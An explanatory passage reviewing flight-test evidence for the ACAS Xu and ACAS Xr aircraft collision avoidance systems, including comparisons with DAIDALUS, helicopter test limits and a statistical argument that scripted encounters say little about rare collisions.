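A second series of flights, in the summer of 2017, included 250 scripted encounters. In *Comparative Analysis of ACAS-Xu and DAIDALUS Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, Davies and Wu (2018) analysed seven of them, in which NASA's Ikhana met a small crewed aircraft. They ran DAIDALUS, a NASA reference algorithm, on the recorded flights and compared its alerts with those of ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu gave its early alerts about 3 seconds sooner on average. Its collision avoidance alerts came 10 to 15 seconds later than the nearest equivalent in DAIDALUS, which Davies and Wu expected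 because those alerts protect a smaller zone.

In three of the seven encounters, ACAS Xu gave no collision avoidance alert. All three used the same configuration, but Davies and Wu could not tell whether that was the cause. The pilot was following the system's earlier guidance and may have removed the danger before an alert was due, so the missing alerts are not necessarily failures.

The aircraft in this series carried the precomputed tables, not the neural networks that imitate them. The flights therefore provide no direct evidence about the collisions that Bak and Tran found with the networks.

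Safety rules also limit what a flight test can show. In *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*, Rorie and Smith (2024) report 33 test encounters between two helicopters, one carrying the rotorcraft version of ACAS X. The pilots never overrode an advisory that told them to manoeuvre, although they found several of these advisories unacceptable. Rorie and Smith also note that the system had no spoken alert to tell pilots to accelerate when an advisory came at low speed.

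The planned paths kept the helicopters at least 0.1 nautical miles (608 feet) apart horizontally and 150 feet vertically, or 0.2 nautical miles apart if they were at the same altitude. These distances are outside the limits for a near mid-air collision, so none would have occurred on these paths even if the system had done nothing, and the tests could not show that the system prevents them. The tests could have shown the system turning the helicopters towards each other, but the crews would have abandoned the run if the helicopters were 0.25 nautical miles apart and not yet moving apart.

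More recently, Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* describes scripted encounters between a remotely commanded Cessna 208B and a smaller Cessna. The 208B carried a system based on ACAS X. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* describes the company's main result as further validation of how ACAS X changes its behaviour near airports.

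Even a long series of successful flights is weak evidence that no starting state leads to a collision. Bak and Tran's simulations of the networks in level flight produced about one collision in 88,000 encounters. A test aircraft using those networks in 250 encounters drawn the same way would have had about a 0.3% chance of at least one collision. If 250 randomly drawn encounters produced no collisions, that would only rule out, with 95% confidence, collision rates above about 1.2%. Scripted encounters don't support even that estimate, because engineers choose them instead of drawing them at random.
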